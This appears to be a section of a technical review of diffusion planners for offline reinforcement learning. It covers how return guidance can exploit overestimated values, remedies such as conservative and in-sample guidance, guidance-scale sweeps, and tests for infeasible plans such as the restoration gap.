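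Diffuser's predictor is trained on sums of rewards that an agent actually received, so an error in one prediction never becomes the target for another. But guidance still performs the final maximization of the predicted return. It also searches a much larger space, since a 32-step plan for the simulated cheetah contains 736 numbers.

Observed returns also have a drawback. They measure how well the recorded controller did, so they can be too low for a state from which a better controller would succeed. Bootstrapping can combine the good parts of different recordings. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025) notes that a planner's critic can estimate the value of either the recorded behavior or an improved policy. Estimating the value of an improved policy can reintroduce bootstrapping errors. Ki and colleagues also observed value exploitation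 without any gradient. When they picked the top-rated of 500 or 5,000 unguided maze plans, the chosen plans tended to be out of distribution and have inflated values.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) avoids bootstrapping and much of the extrapolation by measuring the results of guidance. At each denoising step in training, the method tries every available guidance weight, finishes the plan under a fixed controller and scores the result. A network then learns to predict these scores, so its training data include guided plans, which Diffuser's return predictor is not trained on. But the method needs a way to score any newly generated plan, which a fixed set of recorded returns does not provide.

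A learned dynamics model could supply the missing experience, but *Policy-Guided Diffusion* (Jackson, Matthews et al., 2024) warns that a policy can exploit the model's errors instead. Its method creates synthetic training data by guiding a trajectory diffusion model toward actions that are likely under a given policy. It uses no return gradient, so sampling does not directly maximize a predicted return. Training on this data improved an existing offline method by 11.2% on the locomotion tasks.

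### Conservative values

The most direct remedy is to lower the predicted return of unfamiliar plans. In the example, this could mean subtracting cx² from Ĵ. Exact guidance then gives plans with an average x of α/(1 + 2cα), which approaches 1/(2c) as α grows. With c = 1/4, the limit is 2, where the true return reaches its maximum of 1. With c = 1, the limit is 0.5, where the true return is only 0.44. With c = 0.05, the limit is 10, and the true return still falls sharply. A penalty of the right size makes strong guidance safe, but choosing that size requires knowing about returns outside the data.

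Gulcehre and colleagues penalize the critic unless its value for an unseen action is at least a fixed margin below its value for the recorded action. They give more weight to recordings with high returns, because otherwise the penalty would favor common actions over good ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used earlier method, also lowers the values of unseen actions, but without this weighting.

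Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue that conservative training can make value estimates too pessimistic even for familiar actions. In a planner, penalizing unfamiliar plans also discourages useful stitching.

A milder version appears in *Guided Flow Policy* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard et al., 2025). Its optional training target averages the value of an action from the value-maximizing policy, which may be too high, and the value of an action from a policy that imitates good recorded actions, which may be too low. This helped substantially in some cases, but the average may still be too high.

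Another approach is to predict a range of possible returns and use the lower part. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* drops the highest quantiles of the predicted return to get a conservative estimate for guidance. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) uses quantiles to guide a diffusion planner with the distribution of returns instead of only the mean. Quantiles are useful when the same plan can turn out well or badly. They do not reliably show when a plan is unlike the training data, because a network can predict a narrow range of returns for such a plan.

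### Expectile values from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unseen actions during training. It learns a value V(s) for each state by fitting the Q values of the actions recorded there, with a squared error weighted by κ when Q(s, a) is above V(s) and by 1 − κ when it is below. This V(s) is called an expectile. If half the recorded actions have value 0 and half have value 10, the expectile is 10κ. It equals the average, 5, at κ = 0.5, rises to 9 at κ = 0.9, and approaches 10, the value of the best recorded action, as κ approaches 1.

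The method then fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′) with the ordinary squared error. It still bootstraps, but only through recorded actions. The asymmetric error applies across actions, not across outcomes of the same action, so a lucky transition does not by itself make an action look good.

Zhang and colleagues caution that values learned only from recorded actions may stay close to those of the recorded policy, which limits improvement when that policy is poor. Guidance raises a separate problem, because a sampler that follows the gradient of Q can reach actions that were not recorded. Training on recorded actions prevents bad values from spreading, but it does not determine Q for those other actions.

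### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble consists of several predictors that differ in their random starting points or training samples. The planner can use the lowest prediction, or a lower confidence bound equal to the mean prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Where the data determine the return, the predictors should agree, so either method should lower the estimate only slightly. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) combines a diffusion policy with an ensemble and a lower confidence bound of this kind.

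The members can agree and all be wrong if they share a wrong assumption. In the example, suppose that each member fits a straight line to its own 1,000 recorded plans. At x = 4 their predictions have a standard deviation of only about 0.1, but all of them are too high by about 3.75. To cancel the error, the penalty would have to be more than 35 standard deviations. Adding members would give a more accurate estimate of the disagreement but would not make it larger.

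Neural networks are more flexible than straight lines, so their predictions outside the data usually differ more. Still, Zhang and colleagues note that ensembles often lack diversity and may need tens or hundreds of Q functions, which takes a lot of computation.

An alternative method cuts recorded trajectories into overlapping windows, adds up the rewards in each window, and trains a generative model on these partial returns. For a given state and action, it draws several returns from this model and treats a wide spread as a sign of risk. It then lowers the values of risky actions and adjusts the others only mildly. The method performs well on D4RL. But the spread can be wide because outcomes vary rather than because data are missing, and it can be narrow even where there are no data.

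### In-sample guidance

*Diffusion-DICE* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that even exact guidance can learn from inflated values. Contrastive energy prediction needs several actions for each state, but recordings typically contain one, so the method draws extra actions from the diffusion model and scores them with the critic. If some of these actions lie outside the data and have inflated scores, the guidance network learns to steer toward them.

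Diffusion-DICE trains its guidance on recorded actions only. It first estimates a weight w for each one, which measures how much more often the optimal policy would use that action than the data do. It then adds noise to the recorded actions and trains a network g to minimize

E[w · exp(−g) + g]

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives g = log E[w], where the average is over the recorded actions that could have produced the noisy one. The gradient of g is the exact guidance for these weights, and one recorded action per state is enough to learn it.

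The weights also grow slowly. If A is the amount by which an action's value exceeds the value of its state, the weight w is 1 + A/2 for positive A and exp(A) for negative A. At A = 10 the weight is 6, compared with about 22,000 under an exponential rule, so one inflated value has less influence. After guided sampling, the method draws a few candidate actions and executes the one with the highest Q value.

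Mao and colleagues tested the idea on a problem whose 1,500 recorded actions form a ring in the plane. The true reward is highest on the ring's outer edge, but the learned reward model also assigned high values to the empty center. Contrastive guidance moved actions into the center, and selection without guidance also chose overrated actions, while Diffusion-DICE produced actions on the outer edge.

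They also compared predicted and achieved returns by running 10 episodes with the guidance step and 10 without it, using the same critic and diffusion model. The guided version had lower average Q values but higher scores. Accurate Q values would normally be higher for the better policy, so the result suggests that guidance reduced overestimation. It does not show by how much, because Q values and normalized scores have different scales and the two versions visited different states.

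Selecting the action with the highest Q value brings back some of the risk. In one AntMaze task, the score fell from 82.0 with a single candidate to 51.8 with 16. On a cheetah task, it rose from 48.8 with 8 candidates to 60.0 with 128, the largest number tested. The best number of candidates depends on how reliable the critic is for the task.

The table averages the scores that Mao and colleagues list for nine locomotion datasets and six AntMaze datasets. They took most of the scores for other methods from the original papers.

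| Method | Use of value estimates | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Lowers values of unseen actions | 77.6 | 52.9 |
| IQL | Learns expectiles from recorded actions | 77.8 | 63.8 |
| IDQL | Uses IQL values to select diffusion samples | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Contrastive energy prediction | Scores generated actions to learn guidance | 86.6 | 78.3 |
| Diffusion-DICE | Learns guidance from recorded actions, then selects | 90.6 | 83.0 |

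These systems differ in their policies and critics as well as their remedies, so the table does not isolate the effect of any single remedy. The diffusion methods may score better partly because they use diffusion policies.

All five methods choose single actions, so a planner would have to extend in-sample guidance to whole plans. In the one-number example, this would help because the recordings cover a limited range of x. Among 1,000 recorded plans, the largest x is typically about 3.2. With weights of exp(αĴ) and α = 6, guidance that reproduced the weighted recordings would produce plans near that value, where the true return is about 0.6. Ordinary guidance would use the same inaccurate predictor but produce plans centered on x = 6, with an average true return of −3.25. A guidance network that extrapolated beyond the recordings could still push plans past 3.2, especially if the planner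 multiplied the network's gradient by a large number.

Mao and colleagues list slow, compute-intensive sampling as one limitation, and they expect diffusion models to perform worse when data are scarce. A critic is also most likely to extrapolate badly with little data.

### Value-guided repulsion

*Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that turns noise into an action in one step. Training pulls each generated action toward the recorded action and pushes generated actions apart to keep them diverse. In an earlier version, DriftQL, the push depended only on distance. The new method makes low-valued neighbors push harder, so generated actions move away from poor alternatives while the pull toward the data stays the same.

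How hard each neighbor pushes depends on differences in value, divided by the typical spread of values within a state so that the critic's raw scale does not matter. If two neighbors are equally far away and their values differ by one typical spread, the worse one pushes exp(1/β) times as hard as the better one, where β is an adjustable temperature. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.05, a setting that reduced success in the giant AntMaze.

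Compared with DriftQL, the method raised the average success rate from 60% to 74% in the giant AntMaze and from 25% to 58% on a task with two cubes. When Hao and colleagues reversed the value differences, success fell almost to zero in a humanoid maze and a puzzle. Shuffling the differences was worse than leaving them out. The critics must therefore have ranked actions usefully on these tasks, but a badly wrong ranking could sharply reduce success. The researchers acknowledge that wrong rankings can push the policy away from good actions. A second training term also raises the critic's output directly, so the policy can still exploit overestimated values.

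### Adjusting guidance to the critic's reliability

Hao and colleagues suggest weakening value guidance where the critic is uncertain. *DPDP* (2026), which uses one fixed value strength per group of tasks, likewise proposes varying the strength by state, giving the critic more influence where its estimates are reliable. Both proposals are left to future work and require identifying unreliable value estimates, which is already difficult with ensembles.

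Choosing the guidance strength with the highest predicted return relies on the same faulty predictor that guidance exploits. In the one-number example, predicted return rises without limit as α increases, so this rule would always select the largest α allowed, although true return peaks at α = 2. *CFG-Policy* (2026) tunes the guidance weight of an action policy by estimated value, subject to a constraint that keeps the sampler from purely exploiting the critic. Part of its theoretical argument assumes that the critic's objective equals the true return. Where that assumption fails, protection against exploitation has to come from the constraint.

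## What happens to plans as the guidance scale is raised

### Diffuser's published scales

In an appendix, Janner and colleagues report using a guidance scale of 0.1 with Diffuser for every task except hopper-medium-expert, where they used 0.0001. That task's dataset mixes recordings of a one-legged robot run by a partly trained controller and by an expert one. The scale also depends on the length of the plan. Shortening the simulated cheetah's plan from 32 steps to 4 meant lowering the scale from 0.1 to about 0.001.

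The thousandfold difference between 0.1 and 0.0001 suggests that Diffuser is sensitive to α and that 0.1 worked badly on hopper-medium-expert. In theory, guidance at α = 0.0001 does almost nothing. Even if two plans' predicted returns differ by 1,000, the factor exp(αĴ) favors the higher one by only 1.1 to 1. Diffuser's score of 103.3 on this dataset may therefore come mostly from the unguided model. But plain imitation of the recorded actions scored only 52.5, so either the diffusion model imitates much better or the predictor's gradient is so steep that a tiny α still matters. A run with α = 0 would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

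Value exploitation could explain the small scale, but so could a steeper gradient, since each dataset has its own return predictor and this one's may be steeper. Half of the recordings also already show expert behavior, so guidance has little to add. A hopper falls easily too, so guidance that makes the planned actions and states slightly inconsistent could make it fall even if the predicted return were accurate. Reward units can't explain the small scale, because the other two hopper datasets have the same robot and reward and use 0.1. A higher predicted return at 0.1 than at 0.0001, together with a lower achieved return, would be evidence of exploitation. The paper reports only the achieved return, and only at the chosen scale.

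Scales can differ this much even without a learned return predictor. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) guides plans with hand-written functions, so there are no prediction errors to exploit. Its planner, TDP, uses a scale of 62.5 in a maze, 100 for a robot arm and 0.1 for a four-legged robot. In the maze and arm tasks, the function is minus the summed distance to a target, and its slope is 1 for each state in the plan. For the four-legged robot, the function is a sum of narrow peaks around several goals, and its slope reaches about 69 near the most important goal. Part of the difference in scale only compensates for this steeper function.

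### Why scales from different papers are not comparable

Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies the gradient by 100, so α must be 100 times smaller to move the plan equally far. Scaling the states by the same factor has an even larger effect. Suppose a position varies by about 10 meters and the software divides it by 10 before training. The gradient with respect to the normalized position is then 10 times larger, and each normalized unit represents 10 meters, so the same α and noise covariance move the plan 100 times as far in meters.

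The covariance depends on the noise schedule and the number of denoising steps. TDP multiplies each guidance update by the variance of the noise in that step, which is small when a sampler takes 256 or 1,000 steps. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) also guides maze plans by summed distance to the goal. Its scales are much smaller than TDP's, but that doesn't mean its guidance is weaker. They range from 0 to 2 in the medium and large point mazes, from 0.5 to 4 in the giant one, and from 0 to 5 for the four-legged robot.

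Some planners remove the size of the gradient altogether. Seo and Park (2026), in *ChronoForest*, convert the direction toward a goal to unit length, so multiplying the value estimate by 10 changes nothing. A separate step size then sets the strength:

η_i = min(η_max, κ√((1 − c_i)/c_i))

Here κ and η_max are constants, and c_i is close to 1 for a nearly clean plan. Seo and Park write that later denoising stages allow stronger corrections, but in this formula the step size starts at its cap and shrinks toward zero as the noise disappears.

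The scale in classifier-free guidance is not measured in units of reward, but the effect of a given scale still depends on how much the conditional and unconditional predictions differ.

Samplers that add Gaussian noise at every step allow a more comparable measure of guidance strength than α. Guidance moves the mean of a step by αΣg, where Σ is the covariance of the step's noise and g is the gradient of the predicted return. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then ½α²gᵀΣg between the guided and unguided steps. Summing this over the denoising steps and averaging over guided samples gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between finished guided and unguided plans. Changing the reward units doesn't affect the total as long as α changes to match. Papers could report it next to α with little extra work.

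### Predicted return, achieved return and feasibility

Lu and colleagues point out that the reward-weighted distribution over single actions solves an optimization problem. Similarly, the reward-weighted distribution over plans maximizes the average predicted return minus 1/α times the KL divergence from the recorded behavior. A larger α therefore reduces the penalty for departing from the data.

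For an exact sampler, two of the resulting changes follow directly:

d/dα E_α[Ĵ] = Var_α(Ĵ)

d/dα KL = α·Var_α(Ĵ)

As the guidance scale α rises, predicted return and distance from the data both increase until all the sampled plans have the same predicted return. Neither can fall, because their rates of change scale with the variance of predicted return across plans, which is never negative. Achieved return and the share of infeasible plans can each rise or fall.

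Together, the three curves help diagnose what goes wrong as α rises. If predicted return falls, the sampler is no longer following its target, perhaps because the guidance is inexact or the steps are too large. If predicted return rises while achieved return falls, the predictor may be overestimating the return of feasible plans, or the agent may be unable to carry out the plans. The share of infeasible plans helps distinguish these two cases.

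Few experiments provide even two of the curves. Lu and colleagues compare guidance settings for single actions, so their results don't show whether whole plans remain feasible.

### A sweep that measures feasibility and success

*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the most informative sweep of the guidance scale. Its method, DSP, generates a subgoal instead of a whole plan. The subgoal is a state for the agent to reach a fixed number of steps later, and a separate policy chooses actions to reach it. DSP uses classifier-free guidance to steer the subgoals toward the final goal.

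The experiment kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the guidance scale. In AntMaze-Giant, a four-legged robot crosses a very large maze. In Scene-Play, a robot arm handles objects such as a drawer, a window and a cube. The table gives the share of tasks completed, the share of subgoals that were both valid states and reached by the robot, the share that were valid states whether or not the robot reached them, and the subgoals' distance from the training data.

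| Task | Guidance scale | Task success | Valid and reached | Valid | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-Giant | 1 | 46.0% | 68.8% | 100.0% | 1.6 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 3 | 69.2% | 62.1% | 100.0% | 1.7 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 5 | 56.4% | 51.6% | 98.8% | 1.8 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 10 | 27.0% | 40.6% | 96.9% | 2.1 |
| Scene-Play | 1 | 35.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 1.8 |
| Scene-Play | 3 | 50.4% | 90.7% | 96.5% | 2.0 |
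| Scene-Play | 5 | 62.6% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 2.4 |
| Scene-Play | 10 | 35.2% | 45.3% | 84.4% | 3.7 |

Each increase in guidance scale lowers the share of subgoals the robot reaches, but task success rises at first. Moderate guidance is worthwhile because the subgoals lead more directly to the goal, even though the robot reaches fewer of them. Choosing the scale with the largest share of reached subgoals would mean using a scale of 1 on both tasks and giving up 23 to 27 percentage points of success.

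At a guidance scale of 10, 3.1% of subgoals in AntMaze-Giant are invalid states, and 56.3% are valid states that the low-level policy doesn't reach. In Scene-Play, the figures are 15.6% and 39.1%. Checking only for invalid states would therefore miss most of the failed subgoals. However, an unreached subgoal isn't necessarily infeasible, because a better low-level policy might have reached it.

The DSP results show that strong guidance can do harm even without a learned value function. The difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions plays a similar role to a value function, and multiplying it by 10 also multiplies its errors. Ajay and colleagues argue that classifier-free guidance performs better than guidance by a learned Q function because it avoids errors in the learned values, and they may be right, but large scales are still unsafe.

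The DSP paper interprets its scale ω as an exponent. If a subgoal is twice as likely once the final goal is known, a scale of 1 doubles its weight, 5 multiplies it by 32, and 10 multiplies it by 1,024. But above a scale of 1, combining the two predictions doesn't generally sample from this weighted distribution, for the same reason that Diffuser's guidance is inexact. As ω rises, the distribution moves further from the data, and the sampler may also approximate it less accurately. The sweep shows the combined effect, but it has no predicted-return curve, so it can't show whether higher predictions accompany the drop in success.

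Ajay and colleagues used guidance scales between 1.2 and 1.8 for Decision Diffuser, depending on the task, but their paper does not compare results across scales. It does compare results across values of α, but α changes only the variance of the noise added during sampling, not the guidance strength. On hopper-medium-expert, the score was 104.3 with no added noise, 111.8 at half the usual variance and 107.1 at the full variance.

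### Guidance strength in the Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner

TDP first samples a varied set of plans. It then keeps the beginning of each one, adds noise to the rest, and denoises it again under guidance. It executes whichever original or revised plan has the highest guide score. Jeon and colleagues varied the guidance scale on two robot-arm tasks, with 18 samples each time the robot planned.

In the first task, the arm must move four blocks to separate targets. In the second, it must find where to put them. A wide peak in the guide function marks an acceptable place, worth half a point per block, and a narrower peak marks the best place, worth a full point. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum.

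| Guidance scale | Known targets | Choosing where to place blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 38.1 | 67.8 |
| 50 | 38.6 | 68.2 |
| 100 | 37.8 | 67.1 |
| 200 | 36.0 | 64.0 |

Scores are lowest at a guidance scale of 200, but the decline may be due to chance. The paper lists standard errors between 0.07 and 0.14, probably in blocks rather than percentage points. In the first task, each episode's score is a multiple of 25%, so an average near 38% with a standard error of 0.08 percentage points would require more than 20,000 episodes. The main experiments used 100. If the errors are in blocks, an error of 0.08 equals 2 percentage points, and the differences between the best and worst scales are smaller than their standard errors.

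The sweep measures only the score that the complete planner achieves. Because the planner discards most of its samples, individual plans could get considerably worse before the score changes much. The sweep is therefore better evidence that TDP tolerates an eightfold range of scales than that guided plans in general do.

The best guidance scale α also depends on the task. Jeon and colleagues made the robot in Maze2D collect a piece of gold on the way to its goal. With the maze and diffusion model unchanged, the best α depended on how far the gold lay from the route that the unguided model preferred. A low α left the plan on that route, while a high α could produce an infeasible detour.

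There is a mathematical argument that gradient guidance can pull plans off the data manifold. It assumes that the recorded plans lie in a flat subspace and that the guide function has a narrow peak inside the subspace and a wider one outside. According to the proposition, the wider peak draws guided sampling from pure noise out of the subspace. Sampling that starts from an unguided plan with a little added noise stays inside and reaches the better, narrow peak.

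The proof of the first claim uses a noise variance that doesn't match the noise process in its own equation. The proof describes a perfect denoiser, which pulls any displacement from the subspace back at a rate of 1 divided by the noise variance. For the process in the equation, the variance at remaining time s is 1 − exp(−s), or about s near the end of sampling. The pull therefore grows like 1/s while the push from the guide function stays bounded, so the displacement shrinks roughly like s·ln(1/s) and vanishes when sampling finishes. The proof finds a displacement at the end only because it uses a variance of 1 − exp(−√s), which gives a weaker pull of about 1/√s.

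Real samplers take a limited number of steps and use imperfect denoisers, so strong guidance can still leave a plan outside the subspace. But the proposition doesn't include α, so it can't be used to predict the guidance scale at which this happens. The proposition's more useful point is that an objective can favor infeasible plans even if it wasn't learned from data. For example, when a goal is behind a wall, the gradient of the distance to the goal points straight through the wall.

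### What the Maze2D wall crossings leave open

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023) and Lee and Choi (2025) found Maze2D plans that cross walls. Their planners received a start and a goal but no return gradient, so the guidance scale α was zero. These results therefore don't show that reward guidance causes crossings, or that a larger α would add more.

This distinction is easy to miss because Diffuser does use return guidance for locomotion. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* also includes a maze baseline in which Diffuser uses distance guidance instead of a fixed goal. Counting wall crossings in both maze versions would be a simple start, but the guided version both removes the fixed goal and adds a gradient, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of either change.

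### An experiment that would separate the causes

Maze2D would allow a cleaner test, because a map shows whether a plan crosses a wall and a simulator can measure the return the agent achieves by following it. Researchers could train one diffusion model and one return predictor, then sample plans from the same starting noise under several conditions. All conditions would fix the start of the plan, and only one would also fix the goal. For each guidance scale α, the researchers would record the predicted return, the achieved return and the share of plans that cross a wall.

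| Condition | Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, no guidance | No fixed goal, no guidance | The effect of fixing the goal |
| Guidance by the predictor's gradient | Random pushes of the same size | Whether the direction of the push matters |
| Guidance by the predictor's gradient | Unguided plans, resampled with weights exp(αĴ) | Errors in guided sampling |
| Unguided plans, resampled with weights exp(αĴ) | Unguided plans, resampled with weights exp(αJ) | The effect of errors in the predicted return |

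Resampling draws many unguided plans and selects among them with probability proportional to their weights. With enough plans, it reaches the same target distribution as exact guidance without modifying any plan. The sampler is therefore at fault if gradient guidance produces more wall crossings than resampling at the same predicted returns. If plans resampled by Ĵ earn less than plans resampled by the measured return J, the fault is in the predictor. Both faults could occur in the same experiment.

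An experiment would need about 2,200 independent plans per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wall crossings from 5% to 7%. It would also need several separately trained predictors, because another training run could produce different errors.

Resampling becomes impractical when guidance is strong. If predicted returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then 10,000 unguided plans are equivalent to about 180 equally weighted ones at a guidance scale of α = 2, and to about one at α = 3. Above α = 3, researchers could still compare the gradient with random pushes and track all three curves, but they would need another way to approximate exact guidance.

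## Detecting infeasible plans with the restoration gap and other tests

Counting wall crossings requires a map, and a walking robot or an arm that stacks blocks has no equivalent map of every impossible transition. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that need only the recorded data or the trained networks.

### The restoration gap

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, proposed a test that uses the diffusion model itself. It works on a finished plan:

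1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the plan.
2. Remove the noise with the unguided diffusion model, starting from the matching noise level.
3. Measure the distance between the restored plan and the original.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the distances.
5. Flag the plan if the average exceeds a threshold b.

The average in step 4 is the restoration gap:

gap(τ) = E[ ‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖ ]

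Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and "restore" means running all the denoising steps from that noise level down to zero. The idea is that a feasible plan resembles recorded behavior, so the model should turn the noisy version back into something close to the original. A plan that runs through a wall has no recorded plans near it, so denoising should pull it to one side of the wall, far from the original. Step 2 leaves out the return gradient because guidance could push the restored plan back to the same overrated place.

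The restoration gap takes a lot of computation to measure. For the large maze, Lee, Kim and Choi averaged it over 10 noise draws and set the noise level to 0.9, on a scale where 1 is pure noise. Generating a plan there takes 256 denoising steps, while ten full restorations from level 0.9 take about 2,300, or nine times as many. They therefore also trained a network to predict the gap and used that network for guidance.

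### Detection results in Maze2D

Lee, Kim and Choi sampled Diffuser plans for a fixed start and goal in Maze2D-Large and found that plans that crossed a wall had larger restoration gaps than plans that did not. They also ranked plans by restoration gap and found that the agent performed worse with plans that had larger gaps.

For comparison, they ranked plans by two scores from image generation. Both scores use spheres centered on 30,000 recorded samples, each extending to the sample's third-nearest recorded neighbor. The realism score is the largest ratio of a sphere's radius to the plan's distance from the sphere's center, so it is high when a plan lies close to a recorded sample relative to the local spacing of the data. The rarity score is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains the plan. A plan outside every sphere has no rarity score, which is a drawback for detecting infeasible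 plans. Both scores tracked performance less well than the restoration gap did.

A discriminator, a network trained to tell recorded plans from generated ones, also separated wall crossings from normal plans less clearly. Lee, Kim and Choi suggest that it focused on local transitions and missed the plan's overall structure. Its training task may also have contributed, because generated plans can differ from recorded ones in ways unrelated to feasibility.

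They tried noise levels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The link with performance was strongest at 0.9, but among the top 10% of plans every level did better than the realism and rarity scores. A plan can also perform badly because it is slow or indirect, so the best noise level for finding wall crossings could be different.

The paper shows the separation between the two groups as density plots and gives no error rates. Error rates matter because infeasible plans may be uncommon. If 5% of plans crossed a wall, and a test flagged 90% of those and 10% of the others, only about a third of the flagged plans would be infeasible.

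The plots also cover only one start and goal. If half of the recorded plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, strong noise can turn a feasible left-hand plan into a right-hand one, which raises the original plan's restoration gap. A threshold chosen for a goal with one obvious route could therefore reject good plans for a goal with several.

Measuring distance over a whole plan can also obscure a brief violation. If one coordinate jumps by 1 unit at a single step and is otherwise restored perfectly, the distance is 1, whereas a harmless error of 0.1 at each of 384 steps gives a distance of nearly 2. In the block-stacking task, plans with large gaps did include sudden jumps, such as an arm that teleports or grasps a block buried under others. But these are selected pictures, and Lee, Kim and Choi write that their analysis of detection is confined to Maze2D.

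### The error-bound proposition

Lee, Kim and Choi also offer a theoretical guarantee. It concerns the score vector, the gradient of the log density of noisy plans, which the diffusion network estimates. They assume that the score vector has length at most C for every normal plan and at least C + Δ for every infeasible one. For plans with d entries, let

R = √(d + 2√(d·ln(1/δ)) + 2·ln(1/δ))

According to the proposition, if Δ ≥ (2√d + 2R)/σ, then any threshold b ≥ σ(Cσ + √d + R) keeps the rates of false alarms and missed detections at or below 2δ.

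The condition on b cannot be right as stated because it sets no upper limit, and a very large threshold would miss every infeasible plan. The proof also uses an upper limit, b ≤ σ((C + Δ)σ − √d − R), which the proposition omits.

Adding that limit does not fix the bound on missed detections. Restoration adds up many score vectors, one for each small denoising step. The proof requires the sum to be long whenever each vector is long, but vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and the triangle inequality gives only an upper bound on the length of a sum.

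Cancellation is a realistic possibility. In the earlier example, the two routes at −1 and +1 are equally common. For a plan at 0.5, inside the obstacle, the score points toward the routes' average at 0 when the noise level is above about 0.95, and toward the route at +1 when it is lower. The proof also applies its assumptions about finished plans to the noisy plans along the denoising path, which belong to neither group.

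The required difference between the groups is also large. A plan of 384 steps with 6 numbers per step has d = 2,304. With δ = 0.05, R is about 49.8, so Δ must be at least 195.5/σ. For noisy versions of recorded plans, the root-mean-square length of the score vector is at most √d/σ, or 48/σ. Infeasible plans would need score vectors at least four times that long.

More noise makes the condition harder to meet. By Tweedie's formula, the score at a plan is the average clean plan minus the plan itself, divided by σ². If the software scales every entry to lie between −1 and 1, the two plans can be at most 2√d = 96 apart, so the score's length is at most 96/σ². The proposition requires at least 195.5/σ, which is impossible once σ exceeds about 0.49. Lee, Kim and Choi concluded instead that a large σ helps to satisfy the condition, because they considered only how the required difference shrinks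 as σ grows. The restoration gap may still work well in practice, but this proposition doesn't explain why or give a usable threshold.

### Unfamiliar plans and impossible plans

The restoration gap measures how unfamiliar a plan is to the diffusion model. It reflects the laws of motion only through the recorded trajectories the model was trained on. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) relates a similar measure, the self-reconstruction error, to p_θ(τ), the density the model assigns to a plan τ. This error uses a single denoising estimate instead of a full restoration. According to a proposition in the paper, a weighted sum of these errors over all noise levels is an upper bound on −log p_θ(τ), so a small sum would guarantee a high density. A large sum does not prove a low density, and a small error at only one noise level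 guarantees nothing.

A rare but feasible plan can have a larger restoration gap than an infeasible one. Suppose 90% of recorded plans pass the obstacle at −1 and 10% pass it at +1, and the denoiser is exact. The table gives the gap for three plans.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Common route | Rare route | Straight through the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
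| 5 | 0.20 | 1.77 | 1.00 |

With little noise, the model restores the rare route to nearly the same path, and only the obstacle plan has a large gap. With more noise, the model usually replaces the rare route with the common one, so this feasible plan gets the largest gap. Long plans tolerate more noise because many steps carry the same information about the route. If the two routes differ equally over 100 steps, noise of 5 in each step makes them only as hard to tell apart as noise of 0.5 does in the table. This may be why a noise level of 0.9 worked in the large maze.

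The right noise level therefore depends on the task, and some detectors use several. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) classifies each image by its reconstruction errors across a range of noise levels. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies reconstruction error to offline reinforcement learning and reports that several randomly drawn noise levels are more robust than a fixed one. Its method needs only one pass through the network per sample, but it tests actions and states separately, so it can miss a plan whose actions do not produce its states.

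Lee and Choi give an example in which low-density regions contain both feasible and infeasible plans. They used minority guidance to steer Maze2D sampling toward such regions. The resulting plans included feasible shortcuts that Diffuser had missed, but also more infeasible plans. A density threshold strict enough to remove those infeasible plans could also remove the shortcuts.

A plan unlike the training data can still have a low reconstruction error. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) splits the difference in average error between unfamiliar and familiar inputs into two parts. The first reflects the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second compares how hard the two kinds of input are to denoise, and is negative when the unfamiliar inputs are easier. If the second part is negative enough to outweigh the first, unfamiliar inputs have the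 lower average error.

A plan in which the robot stands still could pass this kind of test more easily than a typical recording, even if the robot would fall over in reality. Suppose the entries of recorded plans vary independently around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the test adds noise of the same size. The ideal denoiser then halves every noisy value. The average squared error per entry is 0.5 for recorded plans but 0.25 for a plan in which every entry is 0, meaning the robot is frozen in its average pose. With the full sampling used by the restoration gap, the errors are 1 and 0.75. Likelihood would also favor the frozen plan, because the density is highest at 0.

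Javid and colleagues found this problem with images. For example, a denoiser trained on faces reconstructed photographs of house numbers so well that its errors on the two kinds of image overlapped. They added a second measurement, the sensitivity of the network's intermediate features to small changes in the input. The combination raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier methods. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

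Errors that the diffusion model has learned are harder to detect, because the same network both generates and tests the plan. If it has wrongly learned to blend two routes, it may restore an infeasible plan between them almost exactly, so the restoration gap will be small. Using more noise draws would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

Unfamiliarity does not always lead to failure either. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that recent robot policies can often handle brief and mild departures from their training data. Its detector uses a network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations. The copying error is larger on unfamiliar observations, and the detector predicts failure when the error score for recent observations passes a threshold.

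### What other tests need and miss

Other tests bring in information from outside the diffusion model, or from the execution of the plan.

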